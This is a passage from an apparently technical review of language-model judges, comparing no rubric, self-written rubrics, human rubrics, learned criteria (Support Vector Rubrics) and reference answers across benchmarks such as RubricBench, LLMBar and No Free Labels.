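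All three judges had the same rubrics, so their scores can't show whether the rubric itself improved accuracy. However, Yuan and colleagues showed that it influences LatentGRM's verdicts. For 398 answer pairs, they rewrote one criterion to favour a particular answer, for example by asking for detail instead of brevity. By the end of the latent steps, the odds of the judge choosing the favoured answer had risen on average by a factor of almost 100. Rewording the criterion without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect. When they replayed the latent steps produced under the altered rubric with the original rubric in the prompt, the odds still rose by a factor of about 16, so some of the rubric's influence must come through the latent steps themselves.

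This method makes the judge's reasoning impossible to read directly. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to turn the vectors back into text, and it recovered almost perfectly whether each answer had met each criterion. But they measured this on vectors made by compressing existing written evaluations. The vectors that LatentGRM produces on its own have no original text to compare with, so a fluent reconstruction could still misstate why the judge chose an answer.

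## Prompting experiments with no plan, the model's own plan and a human's plan

A prompting experiment changes a judge's input but not its weights, so researchers can remove the plan or substitute a better one without training another judge. They can also compare how the same judge performs with its own plan and with one written by human experts, which the training experiments did not do.

### Early experiments with self-written criteria

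Prompted judges were writing their own evaluation plans two years before EvalPlanner. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score news summaries for qualities such as coherence. Their prompt defined the quality and ended with "Evaluation Steps:", which GPT-4 completed with a short procedure for reading the article, comparing the summary with it and choosing a score. GPT-4's scores had an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.514 with these steps and 0.500 without them, where 1 means identical rankings. These averages don't quite match the table's figures for the separate qualities, but the gain is about 0.015 either way. Removing what appears to be the human-written definition of each quality lowered the average more, to 0.479.

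Saha, the first author of EvalPlanner, had worked on planning before. In *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (2023), Saha, Levy and colleagues had a model write criteria from the question alone, score both answers on each criterion in a separate call, and then combine the scores. They tested this with LLaMA-2-70B-chat on MT-Bench writing questions and let the judge declare a tie.

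| Method | Agreement with humans | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 43% | 51.7% |
| Own criteria, all judged in one call | 43% | 43.0% |
| Majority vote over repeated evaluations | 52% | 35.7% |
| Own criteria, each judged in its own call | 55% | 17.3% |

The plan did not improve agreement in the second row, which is the closest to EvalPlanner because both judges write the plan and the checks as one text. The majority vote, which had no plan but used as many evaluations as Branch-Solve-Merge had criteria, achieved three quarters of the full method's gain. Separate checks did make the judge much more consistent. With GPT-4, a stronger judge, the full method raised agreement from 59% to 62%.

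The third early experiment is more favourable to planning. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a test set that later supplied most of RewardBench's harder chat pairs. In LLMBar's 319 adversarial pairs, the answer that doesn't follow the instruction is often more polished. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on these pairs, averaged over both orders of the answers.

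| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 73.1 |
| With three general rules | 80.8 |
| Rules and a brief explanation before the verdict | 76.6 |
| Rules and up to three criteria of its own | 82.0 |
| Rules and a reference answer of its own | 82.6 |
| Rules, own criteria and own reference answer | 82.8 |

The three rules, which the researchers wrote once for all tasks, added 7.7 points. One is that the judge should put precise instruction-following ahead of helpfulness and detail. GPT-4's own criteria added only 1.2 points more, well within the sampling error for so few pairs. Writing an explanation first lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations often favoured the more polished answer.

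GPT-4 therefore did 5.4 points better with criteria written in advance than with free reasoning. This counts against the hypothesis that any extra reasoning helps as much as a plan, although the free reasoning was brief and came from a 2023 model. The benefit of criteria also varied by model. Compared with the rules alone, adding criteria raised ChatGPT's score by 6.7 points, though it remained below chance. LLaMA-2 and PaLM 2 gained about one point, and Falcon lost about one.

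### RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) tests the same idea on more pairs and newer models, and adds human rubrics. Its 1,147 hard pairs come from three existing collections: HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. Chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs, coding and science make up about 24% each, and the rest test instruction following and safety.

A pair qualified if (1) its instruction had several requirements, including unstated ones; (2) the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, was better formatted or sounded more confident; or (3) judge models made at least two different reasoning errors when evaluating the pair.

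Nine expert annotators wrote the human rubrics. Two of them worked separately on each instruction, without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question about a single requirement, and most rubrics have four to six criteria. Some requirements are implicit, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people.

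Zhang and colleagues then ran each judge in three conditions. In the first, the judge had no rubric. In the second, it wrote a rubric from the instruction alone, checked both answers against every item, and gave a verdict. In the third, it made the same checks with the human rubric. The judge wrote its own rubric before it received the answers, so the rubric could not depend on them. The finished EvalPlanner judge does not guarantee this independence.

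| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from own rubric | Further gain from human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | +19.0 | +27.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | +6.5 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | +3.1 | +28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | +4.4 | +28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | +1.6 | +27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | +2.4 | +24.9 |
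| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | +3.1 | +22.1 |

Every judge did better with its own rubric than with none. For the last five in the table, the gain was only 1.6 to 4.4 points, and the standard error of each gain could be as large as 2 points. The two judges that gained most had started well below the 50% expected from guessing. One of them, DeepSeek, gained 19 points and ended slightly above 50%.

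The gains from human rubrics are far too large to be sampling error, and they are similar for weak and strong judges. The judges could evidently do most of the necessary checks once they knew what to check.

### Planning or reasoning?

The first gain may not come from planning. Zhang and colleagues describe the judge without a rubric as giving its verdict with no explicit intermediate reasoning. If so, the judge with its own rubric not only had a plan but also reasoned about each answer in writing. However, the prompt they print for the judge without a rubric includes an instruction to compare the answers and reason thoroughly before the verdict, so it is unclear how much reasoning this judge wrote.

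A later experiment on the same pairs removes the ambiguity. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge that reasoned before its verdict without a rubric with the same judge using its own rubric.

| Judge | Reasoning, no rubric | Own rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 59.0 | +3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 53.9 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 51.8 | −4.3 |
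| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 64.4 | +7.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 57.9 | 60.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 57.6 | −6.1 |
| Mean | 58.0 | 58.2 | +0.2 |

On average, judges that wrote their own rubric did almost no better than judges that reasoned freely. The effect varied widely, and the largest gains and losses exceed sampling error, so a developer would need to test a particular judge before deciding whether to have it write a rubric.

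For GPT-4o-mini, the measured benefit of a rubric depends heavily on the baseline score without one. That score was 40.2% in the first experiment and 56.1% in the second, on the same pairs and with almost the same printed prompt. Missing reasoning in the first experiment could plausibly explain the difference. The 16-point gap is much larger than the 6.5 points that GPT-4o-mini appeared to gain from its own rubric.

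On ordinary benchmarks, Sun and colleagues found that self-written rubrics made GPT-OSS-120B a less accurate judge. Its average accuracy over twelve categories of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench fell from 87.0% without a rubric to 78.5% with its own. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 80.7%. It rose slightly in two categories, including the one that tests whether answers follow exact instructions, where a list of requirements should help most.

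The scoring prompt probably contributed to the harm because it instructed the judge to use only the rubric, which meant ignoring any serious error the rubric didn't cover. EvalPlanner's execution prompt has a similar instruction to stick to the plan. But criteria can also help on ordinary pairs, as they did in Lail's experiment with GPT-5.4. The near-zero average on RubricBench also fits J1's prompt comparison, in which a separate planning stage made no clear difference.

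### What the models' rubrics leave out

Zhang and colleagues tried sampling several rubrics and having the judge revise its first attempt, which might help if judges sometimes write good rubrics by chance. Neither method came close to the accuracy reached with human rubrics. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Revision changed Gemini's accuracy by less than a percentage point and lowered GPT-4o-mini's slightly.

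Adding human criteria helped steadily. Even with just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, Gemini scored 75.4%, which is 17 points higher than with a complete rubric of its own. With up to eight, it scored 85.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many of the human criteria the models had found. They tested five methods of generating rubrics and used another language model to match the generated criteria to the human ones. Two criteria counted as a match only if essentially the same answers would pass and fail both. The best method, CheckEval, recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, and the worst recovered 26.3%. CheckEval starts from general criteria written by people, so its figure overstates what a model found unaided.

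Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call this the "hallucination rate", but an unmatched criterion can still be reasonable. Claude 4.5 Haiku rated how necessary each criterion was and placed 17.9% of the generated ones in the lowest class, for irrelevant or invented requirements, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. By this measure, most generated criteria were relevant even though they were absent from the human rubric. The matching was also imperfect, as people agreed with the matching model on 79% of a sample of 200. Judging how low a recovery rate of 53.8% is would require knowing how many of one expert's criteria a second expert recovers under the same strict rule.

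Faulty rubrics seem to mislead people as well. On 100 of the pairs, human annotators chose the better answer 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's accuracy fell from 83% to 54%. This is further evidence that the content of the rubric, rather than the skill of the judge, explains most of the gap. However, the annotators did not judge these pairs without a rubric, so it is unclear how much of their drop came from using bad rubrics and how much from losing good ones.

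The missing criteria often concern whether the assistant should do what the user asked. On the safety pairs, most judges with self-written rubrics scored between 25% and 39%, while judges with human rubrics scored about 90% or more. In one example, the user wants a grotesque description of a real singer's headless body. The human rubric requires a refusal, but the generated one rewards supplying the requested details, so a judge that follows it will consistently prefer the wrong answer.

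### A rubric that reverses the verdict

A coding example that doesn't involve safety shows the same problem. The user asks for generic Java code that converts queries from SQL, the standard language for relational databases, to MongoDB, which stores documents, and wants the code "to handle all the cases". Many SQL features have no simple counterpart in MongoDB, so no short program can do this.

Answer A gives a partial converter that recognises parts of a query by matching text patterns, and claims that it handles every case. Answer B explains that full coverage isn't feasible and gives code for a limited subset of SQL.

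The human rubric has three requirements:

1. Acknowledge that handling all cases is unrealistic.
2. Define which queries the code supports and which it excludes.
3. Implement the conversion for that subset.

A fails the first two, while B satisfies all three, so B wins.

The model's rubric instead requires a particular kind of parsing library, such as JSqlParser, and a particular way of structuring the code, neither of which the user requested. It also makes handling all cases mandatory. The judge accepted A because it passed this implementation checklist, and rejected B as incomplete.

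The false requirement here concerns the point on which the answers differ, unlike the mistake in the French pub example. B loses because it admits that its coverage is limited. Removing the bad criteria would not fully solve the problem, because the rubric would still have no criterion that rewards B for being honest about its limits.

The poor rubric made the wrong verdict likely, but the judge also had to apply it badly to reach that verdict. A is a partial converter too, so a careful judge should have failed both answers on completeness. The judge apparently accepted A's claim without checking it. A's text patterns would not satisfy a requirement for a parsing library either.

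### Errors that remain with a human rubric

Even with human rubrics, the strongest judges were wrong on about 15% of pairs. Some of these errors may come from ambiguous pairs or wrong labels. In the test on 100 pairs, people using the human rubrics were wrong on 8 and Gemini on 17, which suggests that very roughly half of the remaining errors come from how models apply a rubric. Zhang and colleagues describe four ways models misapply a rubric, with one example of each.

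In the first case, a user needs a complete replacement for a function that places planets at random. Answer A contains the whole function, while B contains only a fragment and a separate alternative. The rubric correctly makes a complete, reusable version an essential requirement, and the judge correctly finds that B fails it, but the judge still picks B for its better diagnosis and explanation.

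The second failure is weighting the criteria wrongly. For a comic scene about a quarterback, the rubric requires both a real NFL player and screenplay format. Answer A is a screenplay about an invented player. Answer B isn't a screenplay, and it names a real player but places him in a college game. The judge decides that both fail the requirement for a real NFL player, then chooses A because it meets four of the five criteria. Counting is reasonable when a list of yes-or-no questions doesn't indicate which ones matter most, so the error comes partly from the rubric.

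The third failure occurs when both answers satisfy every criterion, so the judge has to use something outside the rubric to choose between them. In a case about drinking enough water, the judge adds its own criterion and chooses the answer it rates as closer to healthy practice. This gap in the plan becomes visible only during execution.

The fourth is a reluctance to reject an answer that doesn't do the task. The example uses the SQL instruction again, but describes the answers differently. Here A attempts the conversion in code that doesn't compile, and B compiles but leaves the conversion logic as comments. The judge chooses B mainly because it compiles, even though B fails the criteria about the conversion. This description of B is hard to reconcile with the earlier one, in which B was honest and functional. The SQL case is therefore better evidence of how a rubric can influence a verdict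 than of which answer was better.

Weighting the criteria, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would help with some of these failures. A rubric could mark some criteria as essential and include a rule for deciding when both answers pass or both fail. But if a judge doesn't apply a requirement it has just marked as essential, it might well not apply the weight either.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

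RubricBench was built to be difficult for judges, which leaves room for larger gaps than on ordinary benchmarks. When the worse answer is longer and better formatted, a judge that relies on its overall impression will often fail, so a rubric that ignores presentation has more errors to correct. Without a rubric, GPT-OSS-120B scored 55.2% on RubricBench and 87.0% on the ordinary benchmarks, where even a perfect rubric could have added only 13 points.

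The selection may also favour rubrics over free reasoning. A pair could qualify if judge models had made several mistakes in their written evaluations. A judge that reasons without a rubric is likely to repeat such mistakes, so it will score lower on these pairs than on a random sample of equally complex tasks.

Human rubrics may reflect the annotators' preferences as well as their expertise. For example, one user writes only "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric requires the answer to point out that the interest rate is missing, ask for it, and avoid calculating with a guess. The response labelled the winner does this, while the loser assumes a rate of 3%. Many people would also prefer the winner, but others would rather have an estimate with the assumption stated. If the people who labelled the pairs and those who wrote the rubrics share such preferences, the rubrics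 will predict the labels even where reasonable users disagree.

The annotators hadn't seen the two answers in a pair, so they could not fit a rubric to them. During quality control, however, Zhang and colleagues tested some of the annotators' rubrics, but none of the judges' own, on other model responses to confirm that they separated good from bad. The human condition is therefore best read as an upper limit on what a good plan could add on these pairs, rather than as an estimate of what a judge could achieve by planning more carefully.

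### Learning the criteria from preferences

Support Vector Rubrics (SVR), from June 2026, nearly reaches that limit without human-written rubrics. Sun and colleagues argue that models write criteria that describe good answers in general, such as clarity or completeness, instead of the criteria needed to tell two close answers apart. SVR learns these distinguishing criteria from existing preference pairs.

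For each of about 36,600 training examples from HelpSteer3, Sun and colleagues showed a language model an instruction with a better and a worse answer, and had it propose criteria that favour the better one. They merged similar proposals into a shared bank, which ended with 1,024 criteria, and then trained a scoring rule to rank the better answer higher. Over three rounds, they looked for pairs that the rule got wrong or barely right, had a model write more answers that were plausible but worse, and added criteria to separate these.

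For an instruction *x* and answers *a* and *b*, the score is

*F*(*x*, *a*, *b*) = Σ_i α_i(*x*) · *w*_i · *z*_i(*x*, *a*, *b*)

*z*_i comes from the judge's check of criterion *i*. It is 1 if only *a* passes, −1 if only *b* passes and 0 if both pass or both fail. It then rises by 0.25 if the judge considers *a* better on this criterion and falls by 0.25 if it considers *b* better. The weight *w*_i is the criterion's general importance. A small network estimates α_i(*x*), the criterion's relevance to this instruction, from the instruction's words. A positive score means *a* wins.

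Take an invented request for a short email, with three criteria.

| Criterion | α · *w* | *z* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains only what the user requested | 0.6 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| Covers the topic fully | 0.2 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| Has clear formatting | 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Total | | | +0.45 |

With these weights, *a* wins. If all three criteria counted equally, the *z* values would sum to −0.25 and *b* would win. The weights thus show which criteria matter more, which a plain checklist does not.

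When judging a new pair, SVR selects six criteria from the instruction alone, so it also chooses what to check before seeing the answers. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it scored 82.8% on RubricBench. The same judge scored 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human ones, so SVR reduced the gap to human rubrics from 24.1 points to 0.3. Four other judges scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with the same bank of criteria. SVR is still weaker on safety, where it scored 83.8% compared with 92.5% for human rubrics. Only 33 of the bank's criteria concern safety, because the training data include few pairs about refusals.

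The weights mattered most. When Sun and colleagues kept the same selected criteria but counted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%. It fell to 73.5% when they generated criteria by asking what makes a good response instead of what separates two answers. Unlike EvalPlanner's published DPO loss, SVR's training directly rewards choosing and weighting criteria that rank answers correctly.

It is less clear that SVR has learned to plan for each task. Sun and colleagues counted how often it selected criteria from each domain in its bank on RubricBench. Of 45,693 selections, 32 were criteria for code and 2 were criteria for science and mathematics, although these tasks make up almost half of the pairs. Yet accuracy rose from 59.0% with the judge's own rubrics to 83.4% with SVR on coding pairs, and from 64.4% to 82.4% on science pairs. Most of that improvement must have come from criteria that are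 general or belong to other domains. SVR may therefore have learned what annotators generally prefer rather than what a particular program or calculation requires.

Some of those regularities may be specific to this data. SVR's training pairs come from HelpSteer3, which is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed 4.86% of the training examples because their wording overlapped with the test sets, but this doesn't remove the shared annotation guidelines and tastes. On the twelve categories from other benchmarks, SVR averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge without a rubric. With SVR, the score rose from 67.5% to 81.9% on exact instructions, which suggests that some of what SVR learned carries over, but fell from 83.3% to 72.4% on safety in RewardBench 2.

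SVR is also about as accurate as the judge with human rubrics, but the two get different pairs right. Only SVR was correct on 152 pairs, only the judge with human rubrics was correct on 155, and both were wrong on 42. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 33 pairs, so they share few weaknesses. In one case that only the judge with human rubrics got right, a user asks for a polished version of a personal statement. One answer offers four suggestions for improving it, and the other provides the revised text. SVR's criteria favour the suggestions for their structure, while the human rubric requires the answer to return the revised statement.

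In other cases, the human rubric leads to the wrong choice and SVR to the right one. For example, when a user wants a polite email explaining that he has no partners yet and will follow up later, the human rubric favours a longer reply because it is more complete, though it adds topics he never mentioned. SVR correctly favours the short one. Of the 42 pairs that both got wrong, Sun and colleagues attribute 18 to differences in taste and 5 to probable labelling errors. In the other 19, a suitable criterion was available but the judge could not apply it reliably, for example when it had to find errors in a multi-step chemistry calculation.

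## Reference answers in the plan, and when they mislead

A reference answer gives a judge the expected result, which a criterion such as "the calculation is correct" leaves out. All four example plans that Saha and colleagues publish for EvalPlanner contain a reference answer or, for the coding task, expected test outputs. A reference can make judging much easier, but a wrong one can mislead the judge more than a poor criterion can, because it directly contradicts the right answer.

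### Where references come from

A reference can come from people, such as an examination board that publishes official answers or an expert who writes a solution for each question in a test set. Such a reference can contain knowledge that the judge lacks, but it takes a long time to write. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write questions with full solutions, and each one took about an hour to create and verify. Nobody can do this for every new request users send to a chatbot.

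A judge can instead write its own reference from the instruction alone, as EvalPlanner does when it plans. This requires only some extra text and works for any request. But a self-written reference contains only what the judge could have worked out anyway, so any benefit must come from solving the task before seeing an answer that could mislead it.

A model can also create a reference by revising the answer under review to improve it, as in *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The revision keeps most of the original's content and structure, so the differences between the two should mainly reflect quality. But any error the model overlooks while revising stays in the reference and then looks correct. EvalPlanner's planning prompt contains no answers, so it cannot produce references this way.

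### The triangle plan

One of EvalPlanner's published plans concerns a geometry problem. The corners of triangle *ABC* lie on a circle, *AB* is a diameter, and angle *A* is 14 degrees. The user asks for angle *B*.

The plan solves the problem in full:

1. Because *AB* is a diameter, the angle opposite it, *C*, is 90 degrees.
2. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees.
3. Angle *B* is therefore 180 − 14 − 90 = 76 degrees.

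It then lists accuracy, completeness and relevance as criteria. With the solution in place, the judge can check accuracy by comparing two numbers. If one answer gives 76 and the other gives 104, the judge can choose the first without following either argument.

A correct solution can reach the reference answer by a different method. For example, a student could note that an angle of 14 degrees at *A* cuts off an arc of 28 degrees. That leaves 152 degrees of the semicircle for the arc opposite *B*, so the angle at *B* is half of that, or 76 degrees. This solution is as good as the one in the plan, but a judge that compared it line by line with the reference could wrongly mark it down.

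Suppose the judge had forgotten the right angle while planning and calculated 180 − 14 = 166. One answer gives 76, and the other makes the same mistake and gives 166. A judge that follows the plan faithfully would mark 76 as inaccurate because it differs from the reference, and accept 166. It would probably make the same choice with the answers in the other order, so a test for position bias would not reveal the problem. The written evaluation would also look careful, with a worked solution and an explicit comparison.

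If the second answer gave 104 instead, neither answer would match 166. The judge would have to choose between them on completeness and relevance, and the correct answer might still win on those grounds rather than on correctness.

A judge that checks the reference can easily catch the mistake, because angles of 14, 90 and 166 degrees add up to 270, and a triangle's angles must add up to 180. But EvalPlanner's execution prompt instructs the judge to stick to the plan, so it may recheck the reference only if a correct solution mentions the right angle.

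### What an official answer adds

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) separates the effect of the reference answer from that of the criteria. The full study uses 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered every question and then graded all the answers, including their own. They also graded a blank sheet and, where the examination board had published official answers, a sheet of those answers.

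For twelve questions with detailed marking schemes, Lin had the same judges grade the same answers under three conditions. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges, so 1 means the judges are interchangeable. The last column shows how far apart the judges placed the answers compared with when they used the full scheme. It is the median over the five questions on which scores differed substantially.

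| Judge receives | Reliability | Spread between answers |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 68% |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well made the judges less reliable and more generous, raising scores by 7.4% of full marks. Such generosity seems common when judges have no reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested twelve judges on single responses without references and found that their ratings bunched near the top of the scale.

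The loss varied widely by question. On a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could work out for themselves, the spread between answers did not shrink. On two questions where an answer could only be checked against the official one, it fell to between 30% and 36%. Reasoning effort barely changed judges' scores when they had the full marking scheme, but without the official answer, GPT-5.6 Luna's scores were closer to the original consensus at high effort than at low. Lin concludes that grading without an official answer "turns back into answering".

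These results do not show that criteria are useless in general. Three of the twelve questions were writing tasks with no official answer, where criteria should matter most, but the judges gave the six models' essays nearly the same marks under every condition. When a question has a published answer, the criteria may largely repeat it. RubricBench's pairs have no such answers, which may explain why human criteria made so much difference there. No human marked the examination answers, so high reliability shows only that the judges agreed, not that their marks were correct.

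Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a judge model with people in *Agent Planning Benchmark*. The benchmark tests whether models can plan tasks that involve software tools, so the plans here are the answers being judged, not evaluation plans. The reference answers came from example solutions that models had expanded and people had checked. On 720 plans, Gemini 3 Pro matched the human labels of whether a plan was correct in 92.22% of cases with the reference and 80.83% without it.

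The published precision and recall make it possible to recover the number of each kind of error.

| Gemini 3 Pro's errors | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a faulty plan (of 307) | 44 | 96 |
| Rejected a sound plan (of 413) | 12 | 42 |

Without the reference, the judge missed more faults and reported more that weren't there. The reference reduced wrong rejections overall, but some risk remained that the judge would reject a sound plan for taking a different route. In a smaller comparison, the judge disagreed with people on 4 of 54 correct plans that differed from the reference and on 4 of 213 that followed it, despite an instruction that a different route is not in itself an error.

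In both experiments, the reference gave the judge outside information. The results show how much a good reference helps, but a judge that writes its own reference may not be able to produce a good one.

### Self-written references compared with human ones

Krumdick and colleagues tested reference answers written by the judge models themselves. Six models answered 160 business and finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions by Zheng and colleagues. Human annotators marked the resulting 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own reference, or with one written by a person.

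The researchers also knew which questions each judge had answered correctly as a candidate. The table uses Cohen's κ to show how well the judges agreed with people when choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
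| GPT-4o | yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | no | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | no | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | no | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | no | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | yes | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | no | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Writing its own reference helped each of the five judges on questions that judge could answer. On questions a judge could not answer, doing so helped none of them and lowered agreement for four. Some of these changes are within the margins of error, but the pattern is consistent. The pattern disappeared when the judges graded one answer at a time, and self-written references produced small gains and losses on both groups of questions. The benefit may therefore be specific to comparisons like EvalPlanner's, in which a reference only has to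 separate two answers.

Whether self-written references help overall thus depends on how many of the questions the judge can answer. For GPT-4o, κ rose by 0.08 on questions it could answer and fell by 0.14 on the others. If κ averaged exactly across questions, which it does only roughly, GPT-4o would have to answer about 64% of them correctly to break even. It answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so the net benefit there was probably close to zero.

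Human references helped every judge on both groups of questions, and helped most on questions the judge had failed. They seem to have helped because they were correct, not because people wrote them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its human-verified answers were nearly as useful to the five judges as human-written references, with an average κ of 0.61 against 0.69. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and fell to 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain a mistake, mainly because judges rejected correct answers. A developer can therefore let a model draft the references, as long as someone checks them.

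Such checks are worthwhile even for references that have been used for years. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 of the GPT-4-written references that come with MT-Bench and found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of them. Zheng and colleagues' early success with reference-guided grading shows that imperfect references can still help on fairly easy problems, though GPT-4's own references added little on LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

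The judges in *No Free Labels* are now old. Newer ones would probably answer many more of its questions correctly, and so write fewer wrong references. Self-written references would then mislead judges less often, but the effect of a misleading one might not change.

### Why a judge may not notice its own mistake

Judges do not always follow a wrong reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references for factual questions with false ones and told thirteen judges to grade answers by the reference. They counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the reference, even a false one. The table gives results for SciQ, a set of science questions. Random replacements came from other questions and were often absurd, while plausible ones were believable wrong answers.

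| Judge | Random: original reference | Random: false reference | Plausible: original reference | Plausible: false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

Many judges overruled a reference that conflicted with their own knowledge, most often by rejecting an answer that matched it. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the judges were told to use the reference, but it is a useful safeguard when a judge has to find the answer that is actually better. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen overruled the reference much less often, so more capable judges may also be more likely to follow a wrong one.

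The safeguard largely disappeared when the false reference matched the judge's own answer. In one test, Lee and colleagues found questions that each judge answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the reference. The judges then followed these false references almost as reliably as correct ones.

This is a problem for self-written references, because their mistakes often match what the judge would answer anyway. The judge might reject a reference of 166 degrees for the triangle if a person supplied it, but it has less reason to if it has just derived 166 itself. The parallel is not exact, since Lee and colleagues tested recall of facts, and an arithmetic slip may not recur. A judge given a clear solution leading to 76 may well identify what it left out.

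A judge may also be influenced by a reference it never writes down. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave a judge short answers to factual questions without a source to check them against. The judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw the answer alone, but 54% when it also saw the question. They suggest the question led the judge to recall its own answer and use it as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, telling a judge not to write a reference would not stop it from using one.

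### Tasks with many good answers

The triangle problem has one correct result, so an answer that contradicts a correct reference must be wrong. This inference fails for most writing tasks because they have many good answers.

Kumar and colleagues had a judge look for errors in news summaries and short factual answers, and varied its access to a source and a reference. For the summaries, the source was the news article and the reference was a human-written summary. For the short answers, the source was a passage containing the relevant facts and the reference was the correct answer. The scores average the share of errors the judge caught and the share of correct text it did not flag, so guessing gives 50%.

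| Judge also receives | News summaries | Factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56.5 | 64.5 |
| Source | 76.9 | 85.2 |
| Reference | 55.2 | 91.9 |
| Source and reference | 61.8 | 90.3 |

For factual answers, the reference was more useful than the source, partly because a correct answer simply repeats the reference. For news summaries, even a good reference was useless on its own, and adding it to the article did harm. The judge wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences when it had both, compared with 31% when it had only the article. This is probably because two faithful summaries can select different facts, so a sentence that the article supports can look unsupported if the reference omits it.

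References can still be useful for open-ended tasks if the judge treats them as examples. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), references raised the average agreement between eleven open judges from 76.6% to 81.4% across five test sets. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, since a shared reference could lead all the judges to the same mistake. When references came from several frontier models, accuracy rose only from 81.4% with one reference to 82.3% with five, so additional examples added little.

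EvalPlanner's plans differ in how they present their references. The plan for the discriminatory joke presents its polite refusal as what a good response "could be", which leaves room for other refusals. The French pub plan lists what the values "should be", and the judge then faulted both answers for an unimportant difference. An adapted reference might avoid some of these false alarms because it keeps the original answer's choice of content, but the model would still have to detect any errors.

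### When a self-written reference adds information

For tasks with one correct result, a simple model shows when a judge should write its own reference. Suppose each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, and the judge always chooses the answer that matches its reference. If neither matches, it guesses. Let *s* be the probability that its reference is correct, and let *m* be the probability that a wrong reference matches the incorrect answer. The judge's accuracy is then

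*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*) / 2

Let *d* be the judge's accuracy when it checks the answers for errors without a reference. Writing a reference helps if the expression above is greater than *d*. For a judge with *d* = 70%, the requirement is as follows.

| Wrong references that match the incorrect answer | Share of problems the judge must solve |
|---|---|
| None | more than 40% |
| Half | more than 60% |
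| All | more than 70% |

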